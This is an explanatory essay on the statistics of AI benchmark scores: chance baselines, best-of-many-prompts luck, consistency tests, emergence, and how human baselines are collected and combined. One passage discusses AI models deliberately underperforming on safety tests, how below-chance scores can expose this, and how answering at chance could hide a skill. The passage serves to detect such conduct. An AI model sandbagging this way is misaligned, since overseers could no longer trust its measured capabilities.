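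A model that fails this test may still have some skill. A model that knew 5% of the answers on GPQA Diamond and guessed the rest would average just under 29%, and it would get fewer than 61 answers right about seven times in ten. Only a benchmark with more questions could reliably detect so little knowledge.

On a very long test the problem is reversed, because even trivial margins over chance are statistically significant. MMLU has about 14,000 items, so the standard error at chance is below 0.4 points. A program that always answers D, without reading the questions, scores about 27%, which is more than five standard errors above the 25% expected from guessing. The binomial test rules out only random guessing, so a long test makes it more important to measure what a program can score without reading the questions.

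### The best of many tries

The calculation above is for a single attempt. Evaluators often try many prompts and report the best result, which gives luck many more opportunities. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of *t* prompts should face the best of *t* random guessers. They calculate that guesser's expected score as follows:

1. The binomial distribution gives *F*(*k*), the probability that one random guesser gets at most *k* of the *n* items right.
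2. The best of *t* guessers gets at most *k* right only if all of them do. They guess independently, so the probability is *F*(*k*)ᵗ.
3. The probability that the best guesser gets exactly *k* right is therefore *F*(*k*)ᵗ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵗ.
4. Multiplying each *k* by this probability, adding up the results and dividing by *n* gives the expected accuracy of the best guesser.

On 100 two-option items, the best of 10 random guessers averages 57.5%. With 1,000 items, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best one to average that score.

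Beating this baseline is only weak evidence of skill, because the best of 10 guessers will beat 57.5% about half the time. Yauney and Mimno also give a more useful figure, the probability that the best guesser does at least as well as a model with *x* right answers, which is 1 − *F*(*x* − 1)ᵗ. A single random guesser gets at least 60 of 100 two-option items right about 3% of the time, but the best of 10 does so about 25% of the time.

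To see how much this matters, they tested six models with about 7 billion parameters each on 16 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied language tasks. For each model and task, they tried up to 200 prompts, which differed in the solved examples they included, and kept the best. They did this with one, two and four examples per prompt, for a total of 288 results. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance level in 255 cases. In 56 of those, or 22%, it did not beat the score expected from the best of the same number of random guessers.

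This was a hard case for the models because they were small, Yauney and Mimno had compressed them heavily, and no task had more than 200 items. Four of the 16 tasks account for 44 of the 56 lost successes, and eight tasks lost none. In published results from other teams, who used stronger models or fewer prompts, 3% to 10% of apparent successes disappeared. The baseline may also be somewhat too strict, since 200 prompts to one model tend to produce similar answers, so the best of them is less likely to score high by luck than the best of 200 independent guessers.

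An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and testing it on another, because the ordinary chance level applies to the second set. Otherwise, readers need to know how many prompts the evaluator tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers on this kind of prompting from a 2023 conference. Three disclosed that their results were the best of several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of prompts.

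### Asking the same thing again

Evaluators can also expose guesses by repeating an item. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 1 in 64 chance of being right three times in a row, while a model that can solve the item should be right every time. Repeating the identical prompt may reveal little, since many models will give the same reply. Evaluators therefore change something that should make no difference, such as the order of the options or the wording of the question.

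Under the know-or-guess assumption, a model that scores 60% on a four-option test should know about 47% of the answers. If it takes three reshuffled versions of the test, the share of items it gets right in all three should be between 47% and 48%. If that share is only 35%, some of its right answers were neither known nor random. The model probably favoured the right option on those items, but so weakly that a small change could alter its answer.

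Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, altered only the answer options, because rewording questions can introduce mistakes. They shuffled the options, replaced a wrong one with "none of the above", or offered only the right answer and one wrong one. A five-option medical question yields 26 versions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least ten points when the model had to answer every version of a question correctly. MedLlama3, a small model adapted to medicine, scored close to GPT-4o on the ordinary test, but its adjusted score was less than half its accuracy, which by the paper's formula means its accuracy fell by more than 50 points under the stricter rule.

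The stricter rule treats slips as guesses. A model that gets each version of an item right 97% of the time, with independent slips, would get all 26 right only 45% of the time. The adjusted score multiplies accuracy by one minus the drop, which doesn't fully correct for guessing. A blind guesser on a four-option test would still get about 0.19 instead of 0. The share of items right at each level of consistency is easier to interpret than either.

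Repetition can show only that an answer is stable. A model that has memorised the answer key will give stable answers, and so will one that always picks the most carefully worded option, since shuffling the options doesn't change their wording. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models agreed with themselves by asking each one to produce something with a given property and then asking it whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered its own question. After correction for chance, GPT-5.2's agreement with itself was 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.71.

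Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared self-agreement with medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. They found that models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of these mistakes, even after controlling for performance on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to establish why, but the result is a good reason not to assume that consistent answers are correct.

### What a score at chance leaves open

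A model that scores at chance may still have the skill being tested. The prompt may be unclear or leave no room to work through a calculation. The grading program may also extract the wrong answer from the replies. If it takes the first capital letter as the answer, it counts "A careful reading suggests C" as A, and a model that usually answers correctly can score near 25% on a four-option test. Reading a few dozen replies will usually uncover such errors. Adding some very easy items also helps, because a chance-level score even on those indicates a problem with the format.

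Accuracy can also hide progress. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 5% to 24% while another option stays ahead, the model still gets the item wrong. On a task with ten steps that must all be correct, steady improvement in the steps looks like a long period near zero followed by a sudden jump. A model that gets each step right half the time succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, compared with 11% at 80% per step and 60% at 95%.

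This was central to a dispute about "emergent" abilities in 2022 and 2023. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models scored at about chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion clearly did. If abilities appear this way, we can't use tests on today's models to predict what the next models will do.

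In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed the apparent jumps in ability as models grow to the scoring. Most of the jumps occurred under all-or-nothing metrics. When they scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many digits would need changing to correct each answer, the improvement was smooth. Using a larger test, they also found above-chance accuracy in small models that had seemed to be at zero.

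Their explanation covers many of the original examples, but probably not all. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted scores against how well a model predicts text, rather than against its size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even under smooth metrics. A jump in accuracy can also matter when a smooth metric shows gradual improvement, because a user who needs the whole sum to be right gains little from a nearly correct one. A series of scores at chance is still a bad basis for a forecast, so evaluators who want early warning should also track partial credit or the probability of the right answer.

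### Scores below chance

A random guesser can also score below the chance rate through bad luck. On GPQA Diamond, a guesser gets 39 or fewer of the 198 items right (just under 20%) about 5% of the time. A score well below that needs another explanation. If the model answered every item, something must be steering it away from the right options.

The most mundane explanation for a score well below chance is a reversed answer key. A model that scores 20% on a yes/no test would score 80% if the labels were swapped, so the evaluator should check the scoring code first. On a four-option test, a model that knows every answer would score near zero if the key were shifted by one letter.

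Some items have wrong answers that attract anyone with a particular habit or belief. Sánchez Salido and colleagues created such items by replacing the right answer in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. On the English version of MMLU, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 66% to 9% and Gemma 7B from 49% to 7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers suggest that these models had learned from ordinary exams that this option is usually wrong. The best performer, o3-mini, still got 65%. The models date from early 2025 or before, but GPT-5.2's trouble with "none of the above" suggests that some newer models still have this problem.

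Question selection can have a similar effect. If a benchmark's designers keep only the questions that a certain model got wrong, that model will start near zero on the finished test, and closely related models that make the same mistakes may score below chance.

A model might also choose wrong answers on purpose. Clinical psychologists face this problem with patients who may be faking memory loss, and sometimes use a forced-choice test to detect it. The psychologist shows the patient a series of pictures, then pairs each with a new picture and asks which one the patient saw before. Someone with no memory of the pictures would get about half right, and would get 17 or fewer out of 50 right less than 2% of the time. A score that low therefore suggests that the patient recognised the right pictures and avoided them.

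Most people who feign impairment don't score that low. On the Test of Memory Malingering, which has 50 pairs, a score below 45 is therefore a warning sign, because most patients with real memory problems score 45 or higher. This cutoff catches more people, but it depends on knowing how genuinely impaired patients score. The closest equivalent for an AI model would be scores from weaker models with no incentive to underperform.

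Two-option items are best for detecting deliberate underperformance from scores below chance. On 100 of them, a model that gets everything wrong is 10 standard errors below chance, compared with 5.8 on four-option items and 3.3 on ten-option items. The pattern is reversed for scores above chance. However, a model can hide a skill by answering at random and scoring at chance, so showing whether models deliberately underperform in safety tests also requires other evidence.

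### A worked case: judging safety research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals. Four researchers from a group of ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgements. The correct answer for each pair is the proposal that researcher preferred.

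Chance is 50%, and if a model judges each of the 92 pairs once, the standard error at chance is √(0.25/92), or 5.2 points. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, which scored from about 41% to 60%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, and its 60% gives a chance-corrected score of 0.20. The researchers describe that result as narrowly above chance and the other 18 as within two standard errors of chance.

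Even "narrowly above chance" may overstate the result. A random guesser gets 55 or more of the 92 pairs right (59.8%) about 4% of the time, but the best of 19 random guessers does so about half the time. By Yauney and Mimno's method, the best of 19 would average about 60% and the worst about 40%, which is almost exactly the range Baig and colleagues found.

The score of a model with no skill could vary less or more than coin flips would. Each model's score averages over two prompts and both orders of the proposals, so the score of a model that guessed afresh every time would vary less. But the 92 pairs come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in up to ten pairs. A model with firm but arbitrary preferences could get many pairs right or wrong because of a single proposal, so its score would vary more. Real models seem closer to the second case, although their preferences are not entirely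 firm. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probability models gave to their choice by up to 25 percentage points, and the models that changed most tended to score lower.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was not just lucky. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. It also got 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, more than three standard errors above chance. But these results use the same small set of pairs, and picking out the best model and the best subset afterwards makes a high score by chance more likely. I think Fable 5 probably has a little skill, but these results don't prove it.

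If the 69% and the 60% come from the same runs, Fable 5 got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, which is below chance. In these pairs, both proposals answered the same research question. Baig and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the models focused on how well each proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to, which made some of the less favoured proposals attractive. When the researchers hid the question, the models improved by 17 points on these pairs.

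People scored an estimated 77%, or 0.54 after correction for chance. In many pairs, no single researcher had independently judged both proposals, so the team simulated a judge. For each proposal, they drew a score from one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the person behind the answer key, then counted the higher-scoring proposal as preferred. This was possible for 85 of the 92 pairs. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement with the answer key was 83%. The standard error of the 77% is about 4.6 points. The 17-point gap between people and Fable 5 is about two and a half times its own standard error, so it is probably real.

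The human figure depends heavily on how the team selected the pairs. Before discussion, and without selecting for confidence, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* argues that neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimates that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which matches the paper's schedule, and notes that Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web.

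Over all 92 pairs, no model scored far enough below 50% to rule out bad luck. A random guesser gets 36 or fewer right (39%) about 2% of the time. A score below that would be hard to attribute to luck in a single model, but less surprising as the lowest of about 20. If a later model scored that low, the first thing to check would be whether it tends to choose proposals that answer the question closely, as the models in August did. The model could in principle be underperforming deliberately, but a consistent difference in taste would produce the same score.

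Scores near chance on TASTE do not show that models lack research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and experts eight research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power of the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval on its advantage from 1.15 to 4.37 times. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Choosing experiments for a given problem, anticipating a field's next papers, and agreeing with ten researchers about which proposal is better may be different skills.

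## Choosing the people and testing them

Once a model scores clearly above chance, the evaluator needs to know how people do on the same items. That means running an experiment on people, and it is best to start with the claim the baseline has to support. Claiming that most adults can do a task calls for different participants than claiming that a model reads scans as well as a radiologist.

### Which people

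A claim about most people needs a sample of the general public, with a realistic mix of ages, schooling and first languages, but few baselines have one. Ivanova (2024) advises researchers to state which population they are comparing a model with, in *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology*. Psychologists rely too heavily on participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, whose people also wrote a disproportionate share of the text that models learn from.

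Most evaluators use crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) and Prolific. Crowdworkers are quick and cheap to recruit, and they suit items that need only careful reading and common sense. But some answer carelessly, and they may not know a test's conventions, such as how alike two questions must be to count as the same question. An evaluator can teach those conventions with practice examples, which turns crowdworkers into trained non-experts.

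Experts are necessary when the items require specialist knowledge or when the claim is about professional work. Experts are expensive and hard to find, so expert baselines tend to be small. Their expertise is also narrow, so a chemist may be no better than a layperson on a question about ecology.

The choice of people can matter even on a task that looks easy. In CoLA, one of the nine tasks in GLUE, test-takers judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. The score is a correlation with the answer key, multiplied by 100, so random guessing gets about 0. In 2019 crowdworkers scored 66.4, and linguistics PhD students had earlier scored 71.3. BigBird, the leading model at the time, scored 65.4, one point behind the crowdworkers but about six behind the students. The students judged only 200 sentences, so luck may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

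### Checking expertise

Crowdwork platforms let researchers filter workers by the skills they say they have. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026) shows how little such a filter can achieve. People and models classified uses of "they" in Reddit comments as plural (a group), generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or singular (one specific person). Each of the 73 people read a 250-word explanation, worked through ten examples and then labelled 48 comments, which took about an hour.

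| Group | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who listed "English language" as a skill | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other crowdworkers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with high marks in linguistics | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other crowdworkers. Hartmann suspects that workers did not take "English language" to mean linguistics. The students scored about 12 points higher, although English was their second language and the crowdworkers were native speakers.

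The students' lead is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only seven students, the difference between them and the self-declared experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.104), and two of the students had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. All 73 participants were women aged 20 to 27, a group Hartmann chose as most likely to do well, so none of these averages describes the general public.

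A qualifying test is a better check than a ticked box, but it needs enough items. Hartmann tried to remove inattentive participants from the two language-expert groups after collecting their answers. The first step dropped anyone who scored below chance on the comments that made sense only in the context of their Reddit thread. Each person had only four of these, so someone guessing among three labels would pass 41% of the time by getting at least two right. The second step kept the more accurate half of those who remained. The two steps removed 23 of the 41 crowdworkers, but also five of the seven students. The 20 people left averaged 78.5%, lower than the students' average before filtering.

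Selecting people by their accuracy on the test itself also biases the baseline upwards, just as reporting only the best of many prompts inflates a model's score. Screening should use separate items and take place before the test begins, which can also save money. Hartmann's crowdworkers cost $41 per 100 labels, but $93 per 100 labels that survived the filter, compared with $69 for the students.

### Practice and instructions

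Nangia and Bowman collected the human baseline for GLUE in 2019. Human scores already existed for some of its tasks, but researchers had obtained them in different ways, so the pair used one procedure for all nine:

1. They hired crowdworkers through a platform called Hybrid and gave them short written instructions for each task.
2. Each worker answered 20 practice examples, five to a page, and could press a button to reveal the right answers. Workers who scored below 65% could not continue.
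3. Qualified workers labelled 500 randomly chosen test items per task, or 145 for WNLI, which has only 147. Five workers labelled each item, which makes more than 20,000 answers in total.
4. The majority answer counted as the human answer, except on one task with numerical ratings, where the average did.

Pay averaged $17 an hour for the main task and $7.60 for the practice. The 65% passing score was deliberately low, to encourage a reasonable effort. It could do little more than that, because workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Even without seeing them, someone guessing at random on a two-option task would pass about 13% of the time.

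People scored 87.1 on average, compared with 80.5 for BERT and 83.9 for BigBird. These averages combine accuracies, F1 scores and correlations, so they are not percentages of items answered correctly. People beat both models on six tasks and lost to both on three. They lost most heavily on QQP, where the task is to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. People judged 80.4% of the pairs correctly, compared with 89.6% for BigBird.

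The QQP result reflects how little practice people had more than how well they read. Nangia and Bowman could not write concise instructions that matched the answer key, and their sample of its items shows why. The key marks a question about the "actual meaning of life" as equivalent to "What is the meaning of my life?", but marks a question about which European countries offer Indian citizens mostly free university education as different from "What countries provide free education to Indian students?" A model can learn such patterns by training on 364,000 labelled pairs, but a person who has seen 20 has little chance of doing so. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 pairs, its accuracy fell from 89.3% to 77.8%, below that of people.

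Nangia and Bowman also calculated scores on only the items where all five workers agreed. People averaged 93.7 on these and BERT 83.5, so people's lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Workers may disagree because the instructions are unclear or because an item is hard. Nangia and Bowman reasoned that unclear instructions should not affect BERT, which learns the task from its training examples. People gained more than BERT from dropping the disputed items, which suggests that unclear instructions had held people back. The 93.7 is not a baseline for all of GLUE, since leaving out the items that divided people removes many of their mistakes.

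Nangia and Bowman called 87.1 a conservative estimate because their workers were non-experts who had only 20 examples and brief instructions, and people with more training would probably do better. The linguists' higher score on CoLA supports this. A model that scores below a conservative baseline is behind people, but scoring above it may only mean that the model has overtaken briefly trained crowdworkers. The estimate is still probably higher than a typical worker's score, because a majority vote usually beats the average voter.

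Poor instructions can also lower people's scores on a new test. Hartmann's explanation listed "everyone" and "no one" as plural but also classed statements about all members of a group as generic, and many participants followed the second rule. Accepting "generic" on the three affected items would have raised the filtered group's average from 78.5% to 79.7%. A trial run with a few people who can ask questions should expose most such contradictions.

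### Pay, time and tools

SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, and SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, both came with human scores that models soon passed. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had obtained those scores. The table shows six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. The last column gives the highest score among the top five systems in the overall ranking at the time.

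| Task | Items people answered | Hourly pay | Rule for the human score | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 of 3,245 | $23.75 | Majority of five | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| COPA | 100 of 500 | $23.75 | Majority of five | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| RTE | 500 of 3,000 | $17 | Majority of five | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | 300 of 1,400 | Not stated | Average of four people | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| MultiRC | 166 of 166 | Not stated | Majority of four | 81.8 | 89.6 |
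| ReCoRD | 10,000 of 10,000 | $3.60 | Not stated | 91.7 | 96.4 |

The RTE figure comes from Nangia and Bowman's work on GLUE. Workers were paid $9 an hour for the first version of SQuAD and $10.50 for the second. The first version's human score compared one worker's answer with the others' answers, while the second's used a majority vote. Declerck and colleagues also found that benchmark papers often leave out how many people took part, what their backgrounds were, and what training or guidelines they received.

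They suggest that low pay may explain some of the weak human results, such as those on ReCoRD. This is plausible, but the table can't confirm it. People scored lower on BoolQ at $23.75 an hour than on ReCoRD at $3.60, and the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay. To test whether pay matters, an evaluator could randomly assign people to two groups and pay them different rates for the same items. Without such a test, it is safer to pay well and publish the rate.

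Time limits have a more obvious effect. The first version of SQuAD advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes, or one every 24 seconds, and the second version allowed a minute per question. Scores collected at that pace measure how well people do when rushed. If the claim is about how well people can do the task, the evaluator should give them as long as they want and record how long they take.

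The tools people may use should also depend on the claim. Allowing a search engine changes a knowledge test from a measure of what people remember to a measure of how well they can find answers. Even a dictionary can matter, as in WiC, where the task is to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its human participants had no definitions to consult. Declerck and colleagues gave six WiC items to 25 people at a language-technology conference, and the majority disagreed with the answer key on three. That is too few items to estimate how often this happens, but the result shows that people need to know how finely the test distinguishes meanings.

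Ivanova's default is to test people and models under the same conditions and to justify any departure. If people need instructions, the model should get them too. The conditions often can't be identical, since nobody can study 364,000 examples before a test, but evaluators can still publish the conditions for both. Declerck and colleagues also ask evaluators to release each person's answers so that others can recalculate the human score under a different rule.

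Declerck and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks had not shown whether models were superhuman. Models have improved greatly since 2023, but that doesn't make the human scores more reliable.

### How many items and how many people

The most glaring problem, according to Declerck and colleagues, is that people and models answered different sets of items. On BoolQ, people saw only 100 of the 3,245 test items, or 3%. A sample of 100 is too small for a precise score. The percentage matters little, because a random sample of 100 items is almost as informative about a test of 3,245 as about a test of 1,000.

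The standard error of a human score follows the same formula as a random guesser's, with people's accuracy in place of the chance level. For a score of 95% on 100 items, it is √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or 2.2 points, and the 95% margin is about twice that, or 4 points either way. The Wilson interval, which works better near 100%, gives a range from 89% to 98%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 460 items, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,800.

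These margins make some of the comparisons in the table inconclusive. On BoolQ, the human score of 89.0% has a margin of about 6 points, so the best system's 92.4% does not show that it was better than people. On COPA, people got all 100 items right. The formula gives a margin of zero for a perfect score, which can't be correct, because a group whose true score was 97% would get 100 out of 100 about 5% of the time. The best system's 99.4% may therefore have matched or exceeded people's true score. Testing the model on the same items people answered would make these comparisons more precise with almost no extra work.

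The margin of 4 points covers only luck in the choice of items. Another group of participants would also have a different average. Suppose five people take the 100-item test and individuals' abilities vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. The choice of people then adds a standard error of 4/√5, or 1.8 points. Standard errors from independent sources combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total is √(2.2² + 1.8²), or about 2.8 points, and the margin grows from 4 points to about 5.5.

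Having few people and having few items are separate sources of error, so adding more of one does not make up for a shortage of the other. On an easy test where nearly everyone scores about the same, the money is better spent on items. On a hard test, experts may differ by 20 points or more, and an evaluator who can afford only seven of them will have a wide margin of error even with thousands of items. If nobody has time for the whole test, each person can answer a different random part of it, as in Hartmann's study.

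### Participants who secretly use AI

If participants ask a chatbot for the answers, the human baseline partly measures the chatbot's accuracy. Suppose that honest participants score 70% and a chatbot scores 95%. The group then averages 72% if 8% of its members copy the chatbot's answers, and 91% if 84% do.

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 crowdworkers about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and asked at the end whether they had used AI. They suspected AI use if a participant had copied survey text and pasted in outside text, had pasted something for every open question, or had admitted to using AI. On the same five-minute survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. Participants on both platforms had approval ratings above 98%, so a high rating does not guarantee that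 someone will answer without AI.

Nobody knows for certain which answers came from a chatbot, and AI use does not always raise scores. On a multiple-choice comprehension question, 67.4% of suspected AI users answered correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, although all three chatbots that Xu and Malkin tried got it right. They suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest carelessly. But 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk, so the gap may be due more to the platform than to AI.

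The obvious countermeasures helped only somewhat. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use AI, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none, a drop that could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless replies, such as "yes" to an open question. AI use would be even harder to detect on a multiple-choice benchmark, where a participant can photograph the screen and click the option a chatbot recommends without pasting anything.

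Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed workers using AI, and the figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience. These figures don't show how many workers use AI. Of the 44, 28 took unusually fast completion as a sign of AI use. But Xu and Malkin's suspected users were, if anything, slower, with a median time of about ten minutes compared with six for everyone else, so a filter for speed may catch careless people and miss those using a chatbot.

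The safest way to get a baseline for an important claim is to watch people take the test on computers without internet access. This limits the number of participants, but 20 people who certainly answered for themselves are more useful than 200 who may not have. If the test has to be online, evaluators can log copying and switching between windows, and ask participants whether they used AI, promising that the answer won't affect their pay. They should be careful with bonuses for accuracy, which encourage people to try harder but also to ask a chatbot. Xu and Malkin collected their data before AI agents that can fill in a web form by themselves were widely available, so the shares they found may be out of date.

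### Human scores with no study behind them

Some human scores do not come from experiments. Ivanova notes that researchers often assume, without direct evidence, that people would do well on a test, and recommends giving people the exact items and wording that the model received. An assumed score becomes harder to recognise once other writers repeat the number without saying where it came from.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions in more than a hundred subjects. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) says, without giving a source, that human experts score "around 90%" in their own fields, and compares this with a top model score of 48.4%. Other secondary pages repeat the human figure. The benchmark's own paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports results only for models. It describes a gap between models and the "expert human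 frontier", but its evidence is that experts wrote the questions and models failed them. The selection process guaranteed those failures by rejecting questions that models could answer.

The closest figure to a human score in the paper is an expert disagreement rate of 15.4%. Reviewers from US research universities checked a sample of 300 questions, and the question writers could respond to their objections. Subtracting 15.4% from 100% gives about 85%, which estimates how often reviewers accepted the official answer, not how often they would have found it themselves. Some questions draw on the writers' own hands-on research, which even a specialist in the same field might not know about.

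The disagreement rate also makes the 90% figure look doubtful. If the reviewers are right about two-thirds of the answers they dispute, about 10% of the answer key is wrong. A perfect solver would then score about 90%, and experts who occasionally make mistakes would score less.

Humanity's Last Exam should therefore count as a benchmark without a human baseline until someone tests specialists on unseen questions from their own subjects and publishes the scores. A model's score of 48.4% can't yet be described as about half of what experts achieve, because it could be well below a typical specialist's score, or above it.

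## Turning many people's answers into one human score

After the test, an evaluator has a table with a row for each person and a column for each item, and needs a rule for turning it into one number. The choice of rule can change the human score by tens of points. For one benchmark released in March 2026, the human score from the same recorded games is 42% or 100%, depending on the rule.

### Five people who are each right 80% of the time

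Suppose five people take a 100-item test. Each has an 80% chance of getting any item right, and their mistakes are independent of each other. Their mean score is 80%. A majority vote is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which has probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.9421.

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five people are right. All five are wrong with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so at least one is right almost every time.

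| Rule | Human score | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean person | 80% | How well would someone picked at random from this group do? |
| Median person | about 80% | How well does the person in the middle of the group do? |
| Best person | 84% to 85% | How well did the most successful person do? |
| Majority vote | 94% | How well would the group do if it voted on every item? |
| Solved by at least two | 99.3% | Can more than one person here solve each item? |
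| Solved by anyone | 99.97% | Is each item within reach of somebody here? |

The best person's lead in this example is pure luck, because all five are equally able.

The mean and the median differ when a few people score very low or very high. If five people score 95%, 95%, 90%, 85% and 20%, the mean is 77% and the median is 90%. The median is the better summary if the last person gave up after ten minutes. If that person tried hard and found the test baffling, the median makes the test look easier for people than it is.

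The last four scores in the table also depend on how many people took part. With nine voters instead of five, the majority is right 98% of the time, and the top scorer among 20 equally able people would average about 87%. A human score based on any of these rules means little unless the number of people is reported with it.

People's mistakes are rarely independent, since they tend to find the same items hard. At the extreme, everyone gets the same 80 items right and the same 20 wrong, and every rule for combining their answers gives 80%. Voting can also lower the score. If five people answer a yes/no item independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time, although at least one of them is right 92% of the time.

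The "solved by anyone" rule also has a high chance level on multiple-choice tests. If five people guess blindly at four-option questions, at least one of them will be right on 76% of the questions on average. The rule makes more sense when people have to produce an answer they would be unlikely to guess.

A single paper can use different rules for different benchmarks. *VISTA* (2026) compares models with people on three benchmarks. For the first, the official human baseline is the median number of moves among players who finished a level. The second uses the median score of the people who played each game, and the third uses the mean accuracy of 16 adults.

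### ARC-AGI-1: the better of two testers

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are the clearest example of how much the rule for combining people's answers matters, because no version's headline human score means what a reader would probably assume. François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs the series. Each item shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid. Guessing has almost no chance of working, since a grid may have up to 900 cells in ten colours.

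The usual human score for ARC-AGI-1, 98%, is the better of two people's scores. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the two people tried the private evaluation tasks, scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of reliable human data among ARC-AGI-1's weaknesses.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, gave a much lower figure. It recruited 1,729 crowdworkers and covered all 800 public tasks. Each person usually received five tasks, with three tries at each, and about ten people attempted each evaluation task. The average success rate was 76.2% on the 400 training tasks and 64.2% on the 400 evaluation tasks, which are harder.

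| Tries allowed on the evaluation tasks | Average success rate | Tasks solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Two | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Three | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Models get two tries per task on ARC-AGI, so 60.2% is a more comparable human score than the more familiar 64.2%. The score in the last column is about as high as the two testers' scores, but no individual crowdworker achieved it. It shows that almost every task could be solved by at least one person in a group of ten.

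People's results also varied more than the average suggests. Of all participants, 33.8% solved every task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had a 64.2% chance on every task, about 11% would solve all five of their tasks and fewer than 1% would solve none. Some of the spread comes from the 242 people who left early, since solving all or none of two tasks is more likely than solving all or none of five. These dropouts also make the average uncertain. It would be 55.9% if they had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all, although LeGris and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic.

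The gap between 98% and 64% is more likely due to the two testers being unusually able or motivated than to the studies using different tasks. According to Chollet and colleagues, people have generally found the public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones, so the crowdworkers seem to have had the easier test. The two testers' scores are evidence that a capable person can do nearly all of the tasks, while the crowd study is evidence that a typical online worker does not.

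The difference no longer affects whether leading models match human performance. ARC Prize's *Results* page, with scores up to November 20, 2026, lists ten models tied for the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, level with the better tester and far above the average crowdworker. It did matter in late 2024, when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% with modest computing power and 88% with much more. Both scores were well above the average crowdworker's but below those of the two testers.

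### ARC-AGI-2: at least two people per task

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the first version's format but uses more complex rules. Its tasks take people roughly five to ten times as long, yet the human score usually given for it is 100%, compared with 98% for the first version. The scores alone would suggest that people find the new tasks slightly easier.

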